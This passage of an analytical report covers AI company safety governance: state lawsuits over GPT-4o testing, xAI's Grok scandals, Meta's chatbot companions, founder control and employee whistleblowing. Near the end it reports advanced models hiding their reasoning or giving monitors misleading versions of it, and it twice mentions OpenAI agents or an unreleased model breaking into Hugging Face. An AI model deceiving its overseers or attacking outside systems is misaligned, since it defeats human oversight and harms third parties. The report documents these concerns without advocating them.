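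OpenAI responded to the suit by saying it had "industry leading protections and policies" for minors, News From The States reported. OpenAI did not address the testing of GPT-4o in that statement.

Less than two weeks later, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI. The states asked about ChatGPT's sycophancy and the ways OpenAI keeps people using it, among other things, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", Fortune (2026) reported. The subpoena could produce the internal messages that Florida's complaint lacks, though it is not an accusation.

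On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company undermined safety for profit while misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it longer. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

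OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards with experts' help, but acknowledged that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate that version. The states doubt that the current product is any safer. California's separate lawsuit of November 2026, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents.

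As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI or its staff have conceded the best-established facts: the preparedness tests took a week on a compressed schedule, testers sensed a problem with the April 2025 update, and the company was wrong to release it. It remains an allegation that Altman refused a request for more time.

The private plaintiffs would also struggle to connect the week of testing in May 2024 to a death in 2025. The preparedness tests measured whether a model could help with hacking or weapons, act on its own, or persuade people. Only persuasion is at all related to emotional dependence, and another month of the same tests might well have missed it. OpenAI had also updated the model several times by spring 2025. HH can't have contributed to Raine's death, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before its release. The states may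 have an easier task, since Florida counts offering a product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice in itself.

The plaintiffs have better evidence that OpenAI failed to test for a danger its staff knew about. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, asked an earlier model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

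## Companies controlled by their founders: Grok at xAI and chatbot companions at Meta

In January 2026, two companies came under scrutiny for sexual content from their chatbots. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was producing huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. Later that month, a court filing in New Mexico revealed how Meta had decided to let teenagers use AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can act as a friend or romantic partner. Employees at both companies had warned about the risks. Each company was run by a founder whom its board could not dismiss.

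### How a founder keeps control

Most listed companies give each share one vote. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, but its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, holds almost all the Class B shares. This gives him about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the economic interest, according to *Pre-Declaration* (2026), a statement by the British pension investor Railpen before Meta's annual meeting in May.

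Meta's share counts support that figure. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2,196 million Class A shares and 342.4 million Class B shares in April 2026, so the total number of votes was

2,196 million + (10 × 342.4 million) = 5,620 million.

Zuckerberg had 3,419 million of these, or 61%, according to the proxy figure in *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's analysis of the meeting.

A shareholder proposal on the two-class structure won 26.5% of the vote in May. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as the newsletter assumes, more than two-thirds of the other votes must have supported it. A proposal on data protection and AI chatbots won 6.6%, and one linking child safety to executives' pay won 3.4%. Both would almost certainly have failed even without his votes.

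Musk has even more control over xAI. The company bought his social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both purchases as deals between companies "under common control". Musk therefore already controlled xAI during the incidents of 2025 and January 2026, before SpaceX's share structure applied to it.

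SpaceX also has two classes of shares, Class A with one vote each and Class B with ten. When it filed publicly for a stock market listing in May 2026, Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Selling new shares would lower that percentage, but the Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, Fortune (2026) reported. Investors who objected to the plan pointed out in a letter that Musk could be fired only with his own vote.

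As a "controlled company", SpaceX is also exempt from the rule that most directors must be independent. Musk had wanted less control of Tesla, with about 25% of the votes. He wrote in 2024 that this would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", as quoted in *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

These rules limit how far an employee can take a disagreement about safety. Sam Altman had no voting control at OpenAI, so the directors could dismiss him, although he returned within days. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive chooses the directors who would hear a complaint about him. They still have legal duties to the company and can argue with him or resign publicly, but he can replace them if they keep opposing him. An employee who gets no help from the board has to rely on someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a court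 or a journalist.

### Grok's instructions and the antisemitic posts of July 2025

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considered "woke". Like other developers, xAI steers its chatbot partly through the system prompt, a set of written instructions given to the model. Engineers can change these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so a change can reach the public without the tests that normally precede a new release.

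In February 2025, users noticed that someone had added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point", according to Fortune (2025). He thought the system had worked, because xAI let users read the prompt. Publishing the prompt helped, but it meant the public was reviewing the change after it had gone live.

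A much worse failure followed on 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and apologised four days later. It said that new instructions, active for about 16 hours, had told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and had led it to echo the extremist posts it was answering. Musk said it happened because Grok was too compliant and too easy to manipulate.

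A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts that week, mainly over insults to President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

xAI's apology explained the mechanism without saying who had written the instructions, who had approved them or whether any safety employee had seen them. Musk had publicly complained that Grok repeated mainstream media views and had promised to fix it, so the general direction came from him. That is some way short of evidence that he asked for the wording that failed. An engineer trying to please him could have written it, and a review by anyone who tested the bot on a few hateful posts would probably have caught the problem.

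### Grok 4's missing model card

xAI launched Grok 4, its next flagship model, the day after the antisemitic posts. It had not published a model card, and it took more than a month to produce one, according to The Verge. Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI on safety, said at the time that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not judge those tests until the card appeared, by which time the model had been in use for weeks.

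xAI's AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to two people interviewed for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. xAI was younger than OpenAI and could reasonably have had a smaller team, but it was selling a model that it advertised as a match for its rivals' models.

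Nobody has reported that Musk ordered the delay in publishing Grok 4's card or that a safety employee asked him to wait. Google also published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, so the delay doesn't clearly set xAI apart from its competitors.

### The pressure to make Grok popular

The evidence about Musk's role is much stronger for Grok's sexual content. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. They describe a change of direction in spring 2025, around the time Musk left the US government and began spending long hours at xAI, sometimes sleeping in the office.

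Grok was dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps. Two people said that Musk repeatedly promoted "user active seconds" in meetings, a new measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Weeks after his return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. xAI instructed it to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". With these instructions and those for its other companions, xAI openly pursued users' attention. OpenAI had made a subtler version of the same mistake when it judged GPT-4o partly by whether people came back.

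xAI also changed how it trained Grok. The company had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025, one person who worked on the image generator heard that it was fine to label AI-generated nudes. The same person often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Before that, the company had asked members of its human data team, who help to shape Grok's answers, to sign a waiver acknowledging that their work could expose them to disturbing sexual content.

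Safety staff at X, which hosted Grok's public posts, repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages that the tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly breaking the law. X's existing filters mostly looked for copies of known illegal images, so they would not automatically catch a new one made by AI. Two people said the safety teams also had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI. Those teams had already shrunk after Musk bought X. Australia's online safety regulator found that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% and its safety engineers by 80%, The Verge reported.

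The public also had some warning. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok complying with requests to undress women in photographs received more than 27 million views.

### The sexualised images of January 2026

In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph. Early that month, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving. Their reasons are not public, so we don't know whether they left in protest. Their departures left an already small group with less experience just as the product became much easier to misuse.

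Users began asking Grok to put real women into tiny bikinis or sexual poses, and it did. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or more than 11,000 an hour, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Another analysis, quoted by Salvaggio (2026), put the rate at about 6,700 an hour. The estimates may cover different days or use different definitions, but human moderators could not keep up with even the lower rate.

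xAI first responded to press questions with the phrase "legacy media lies". X's safety account then warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, although xAI had built the tool and could have made it refuse.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok's operating principle was to obey the law in each country, and that xAI immediately fixed any failure caused by people hacking its prompts. His denial covers only naked images, while the estimate of 23,000 counted sexualised images whether or not they were nude. Most of the requests reported by The Washington Post were plain instructions that involved no hacking.

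The company limited image generation to paying accounts, which critics said merely let it profit from the abuse. It later said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing where such images were illegal. The Post found that people in the United States could still make them in the Grok app afterward. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

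Grok's daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings at the height of the criticism. After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff.

### How much Musk decided himself

Several people have described Musk as the source of the looser rules. One told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* quotes an insider who said he was "really unhappy" about limits on explicit content, though this may be the same person. Ashley St. Clair, whose likeness users had sexualised with Grok, said Musk often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for unapologetically blunt. She has a reason to think badly of Musk because they are in a custody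 dispute over their son, but her account fits the others.

One former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution".

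xAI had a safety team and published model cards, though one came late, so "zero safety" is an exaggeration. But outside tests suggest that its protections for young people were poor. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* found "a pattern of disregard for child safety" after testing a mobile app that Apple's store rated suitable for ages 13 and up.

No published document shows Musk approving the feature that undressed people or rejecting a specific warning about it. Accounts of his general attitude are consistent, though most are anonymous. xAI was a small company, and Musk attended its meetings and wrote to its engineers. Staff who knew he considered guardrails to be censorship may have held back from proposing them without his having to overrule anyone.

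### Musk's testimony about safety

Musk faced questions about xAI when he testified against OpenAI in April 2026. He told the court that the people building the most advanced AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He could avoid saying much more about it because SpaceX was in the quiet period before its share sale, when securities rules restrict what a company says in public.

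At the OpenAI trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Elon Musk whether he knew about OpenAI's "safety card". Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) counted this against him because xAI issues such documents itself. But "safety card" is an informal name, and xAI calls its own documents model cards, so Musk may have been mocking the phrase. He did not use the opportunity to explain how xAI tests its models.

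Savitt also suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk answered that a person can read such material without becoming racist or sexist. His answer is a fair defence of training on a wide range of text, but it does not address the July posts, which xAI had blamed on instructions.

The jury heard little about Grok's record. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed limited questions on xAI because Musk had raised the difference between nonprofit and for-profit motives, but that she kept out the safety details of particular products. According to Fortune (2026), she told the parties that the trial was not about AI's dangers and remarked that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

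In an earlier deposition, Musk defended xAI by saying that people had linked suicides to ChatGPT but not to Grok, according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026). Lawsuits against OpenAI do allege such a link. But ChatGPT has had far more users than Grok, and a better record on suicides would not excuse a worse record on other harms.

According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had once sought a controlling stake in OpenAI too, and wanted that control to pass to his children when he died. Altman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, and Musk said he wanted to protect OpenAI's mission.

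### What Meta's staff warned about

The evidence from Meta, unlike that from xAI, includes internal messages from the weeks when the company was making its decisions. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained them for a lawsuit over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. They became public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described them the next day.

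Meta released its chatbot companions in early 2024. That January, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. He did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

Zuckerberg appears to have agreed with them on this point. In a February message, an employee relayed his view that adults should not have romantic interactions with underage characters. The same employee wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations for at least the younger teenagers.

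Zuckerberg seems to have been more permissive about other limits. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he believed Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". He also wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. In March, employees discussed romantic chatbots open to users under 18. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI [Meta's generative AI products] off", but that the executives in charge had refused, "stating Mark decision".

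Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations would become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

Torrez's office argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even these selected messages showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic characters.

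Stone is right about both directions, and the state's summary overstates Zuckerberg's resistance if it means that he rejected everything his staff proposed. But Stone's reply, as Reuters quoted it, does not address parental controls. It also does not account for the difference between what Zuckerberg wanted to block and what worried the staff. A ban on explicit conversations for younger teenagers would still permit romantic ones, and it might not protect a 16-year-old.

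Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The evidence of his views comes from colleagues' notes and messages, and "Mark decision" is an employee's report of what other executives said he had decided. Those executives may have reported his decision accurately, or used his name to end an argument. Either way, the staff who wanted parental controls had nobody above Zuckerberg to appeal to, and a junior employee was unlikely to check with him.

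Meta also failed to enforce the limits he had reportedly set. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, and bots that would engage in sexual roleplay with users of any age. That August, Reuters revealed internal guidelines under which it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said the guidelines were a mistake and changed them. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to companions until it could build a new version.

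### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico had sued in December 2023, before Meta released the companions, so most of the case concerned adults who used Facebook and Instagram to exploit children, and features that kept teenagers on the apps. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company "did not deceive anyone" and had repeatedly warned people that harmful content gets through, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026).

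The jury disagreed, and on 24 March 2026 it found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In a second trial in May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that belong to everyone.

He ruled on 6 August that they were. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people's mental health problems. He compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution, an analogy that Meta's lawyers had proposed.

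In his ruling on chatbots, Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet the company expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that some would misuse them. A safety reviewer could apply the same standard before a launch by testing the ways people are likely to use a chatbot, even if those go against the instructions.

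Meta must now prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and stop adults in the state from using the bots to simulate such interactions with a minor. In February 2024, Zuckerberg reportedly wanted nearly the same restriction on adults. The restriction on minors is stricter than the one he reportedly wanted, because it covers romance as well as explicit talk, and older teenagers as well as younger ones.

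Zuckerberg does not appear in the three paragraphs, and neither the jury's penalty nor the judge's order required a finding that he had overruled his safety staff. The claim about his decision on the companions therefore remains an allegation, supported by colleagues' messages.

Meta said after the March verdict that it would appeal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The judge's order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Biedscheid declined to ban features such as infinite scrolling, partly because restricting Meta but not its competitors could unfairly harm the company.

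The two awards total $942 million, or roughly 0.06% of Meta's value, which the Inquirer put at about $1.5 trillion in March. Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading following the jury's verdict. A penalty of that size is unlikely to make investors demand a different approach to safety, and Zuckerberg could outvote them if they did.

### Whether founder control weakens review

Similar failures have happened without this share structure, so it may not be to blame for these. Uber had a hired chief executive at the time of the Tempe crash, and Altman had no voting control when OpenAI ran into trouble over GPT-4o. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, OpenAI also planned an adult mode for ChatGPT over the opposition of Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who raised concerns about its protections against child exploitation.

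Google is harder to classify. When it launched Bard in 2023, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but neither was chief executive. Hired managers made the reported decisions about Bard.

Founder control can even help safety, because a founder who becomes worried about a product can withdraw it without persuading investors to accept the lost revenue. Meta did remove companions for teenagers, though only days before a trial and after months of bad publicity. But a founder's instruction is not enough by itself. Zuckerberg had reportedly ruled out sexualised underage characters in 2024, and journalists still found them a year later, so somebody needed to test whether the restriction worked.

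xAI's position in the market offers another explanation for its behaviour. It was a late entrant trying to catch ChatGPT, and a hired chief executive with the same ranking might also have turned to sexual content to attract users. Such a person might have been more cautious about the legal risk, but two companies are too few to separate the effect of founder control from the effects of competition and of two unusual personalities.

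Boards that founders don't control don't seem to intervene in releases very often either. The clearest exceptions among AI companies are the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested. If most boards would never have stopped a launch, a founder's control of his board removes little protection in practice.

The difference matters most when the chief executive personally wants the risky feature. Reviewers at OpenAI can then hope that the committee will step in, but Meta and xAI have no equivalent. Former xAI employees say that Musk himself wanted fewer restrictions. The company first limited Grok's ability to undress people about seven months after the widely viewed complaint of June 2025, when regulators and the press had already become involved.

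## What happens to employees who object

An employee who thinks a product is unsafe usually tells a manager first. If the manager does nothing, the employee can use an internal hotline, write to the board, complain to a regulator, speak to a journalist or resign. The later steps tend to be riskier, and a company can add to the risk, as OpenAI did until 2024 with the agreements it asked departing employees to sign.

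### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement itself. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox in May 2024.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. The New York Times put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI could also put less visible pressure on former employees by excluding them from share sales. Its shares did not trade on an exchange, so staff could sell them only when the company arranged a sale.

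Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause that allowed it to do so and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Vox then published company papers from April 2023 that contained this power and that Altman had signed. Chief executives sign many documents without studying every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. Within days, OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

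The threat could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they could not know in advance that the company would back down. A lack of public criticism from them before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were content with OpenAI's safety review.

### Complaints to management

A disagreement with management can go on for months without outsiders hearing about it, as Jan Leike's did at OpenAI. He led the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time". He said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

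Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. The company broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the share of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

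Every team at an AI company wants more computing power, and refusing a request can be ordinary budgeting. But OpenAI had made a public promise to this team, which makes the refusals harder to defend. Refusing computing power can also weaken safety work without an executive rejecting any findings, because researchers can't produce findings from experiments they can't run.

Managers can also simply fail to act in time, as happened with Robbie Miller's email five days before the fatal Uber crash.

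### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still there. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
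- It should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It should let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already largely conceded the first demand. It responded to the letter by saying that it valued rigorous debate and that staff could use an anonymous "integrity hotline". The hotline meets part of the second demand, but its reports go to the company, and the signatories had wanted a way to report concerns to people outside it.

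The last principle is the most contentious. It would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then release secrets that the company might have good reason to keep, such as a method for getting around a model's safeguards. The signatories tried to limit such disclosures by requiring employees to use other channels first. But a company would still have to accept the disclosure even if it believed its process had not failed.

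### Hotlines and boards

Hotline reports are confidential, so any successes would be hard for outsiders to see. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, has publicly described using a related internal channel. In December 2023 he found that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, would produce violent and sexualised pictures from innocuous requests. He reported this and asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Jones told CNBC that Microsoft acknowledged the report, kept the product on the market and referred him to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model.

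Jones then posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn. He said Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete it, and he did. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and told CNBC about it. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies. Within days of CNBC's story, Microsoft began blocking some of the requests he had identified. He had been waiting three months, so the publicity probably hastened the change, although Microsoft may already have been working on it.

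Employees who go to the board can come into conflict with managers who consider it disloyal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, sent some OpenAI directors a memo in 2023 about what he saw as weak protection against theft of the company's secrets. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending it. The company dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, the allegation concerned a safety planning document that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

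### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. According to The Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to a financial reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed its non-disparagement terms.

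SEC rules forbid companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible breaches of securities law. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. The complaint therefore had a solid legal basis, if the whistleblowers described OpenAI's agreements correctly. But the SEC had no power to rule on whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for long enough, and no federal regulator was responsible for much of what the whistleblowers wanted to speak about.

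### "Adult mode"

OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica drew objections from staff and from outside experts the company had chosen. Altman announced the plan on X in October 2025, with release planned for that December. He had not told his employees beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation.

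A few hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of experts on mental health and technology, who had no veto. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as "to advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy use of AI. When people criticised the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", Fortune (2025) reported. He compared the feature to R-rated films and promised to protect younger users.

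His comparison is reasonable as far as adults' freedom goes, but the council's objections were mostly about other things. At a briefing in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed the plan, arguing that erotic chats could create unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

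OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but The Decoder reported that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. Even if only a small fraction of those asked for erotica, that would still be a large number of children. Employees also warned about compulsive use and about users seeking more and more extreme material.

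Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also opposed adult mode. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, telling her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was "not related to any issue she raised". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* relays both accounts from the Journal.

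The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with OpenAI having received a genuine complaint that month. The company may also have scrutinized a complaint more closely because the executive was unpopular, which would be difficult for either side to prove. Without the investigation's findings, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these happened. Whatever the reason, colleagues who saw her oppose a product Altman had announced and then lose her job may have become more cautious.

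OpenAI had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on other products first and also citing internal concerns and technical difficulties. According to Futurism, OpenAI told the Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported that the company had confirmed this.

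### Why OpenAI dropped the feature

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision, drawn from the Financial Times. Some employees doubted that erotica served OpenAI's mission. When engineers trained models on data with sexual content, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which was difficult to filter out. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

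The Next Web infers that the investors' objection may have been decisive, and the order of events gives this some support. OpenAI knew in January that its whole council opposed the feature but kept working on it. It dropped the feature in March, the same week it shut down its Sora video app, which had used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned. That week it also listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. OpenAI was cutting back on consumer products, so it had good commercial reasons to drop this one.

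The business risk to OpenAI came partly from the dissent. Investors could worry about the company's reputation because people had told the Journal about the council's warning and the failures of the age checks, and newspapers were repeating the phrase "sexy suicide coach". The technical objection also came from employees. Dissent inside the company had not stopped the project, but it probably became more effective once journalists reported it and investors could see what the project might cost them.

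OpenAI has not permanently ruled out adult mode. In March it said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Resignations and letters in 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not name a release he thought Anthropic should have stopped. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot intimate things and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit them. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers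 and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers.

A resignation gets attention because the employee gives up a well-paid job, but it also removes the objector from the next decision. Hitzig's complaint was specific enough for outsiders to check against OpenAI's later conduct. Sharma's was more general, so readers had to guess whether anything in particular had gone wrong and, if so, what it was.

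More than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their numbers helped protect those who wanted to keep their jobs, because a company would find it difficult to punish so many people. Employers could also accept the request, because a slowdown that bound every company would not put any one of them at a disadvantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on pacing AI development in September 2026.

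The letter did not ask any company to withhold a particular model, but by November some employees were considering that question. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

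Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

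The report is good evidence that the fear is widespread, because two dozen sources is a lot for a story about internal debates. It is weaker evidence of how executives would act, because the sources were making predictions, and Mills does not describe an executive overruling a reviewer who wanted to hold back one of these models. Some of her sources may also work outside the two companies. Anthropic's reply raises a problem for staff who would accept internal use as a compromise, since an unreleased model was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

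### Three dismissals at OpenAI

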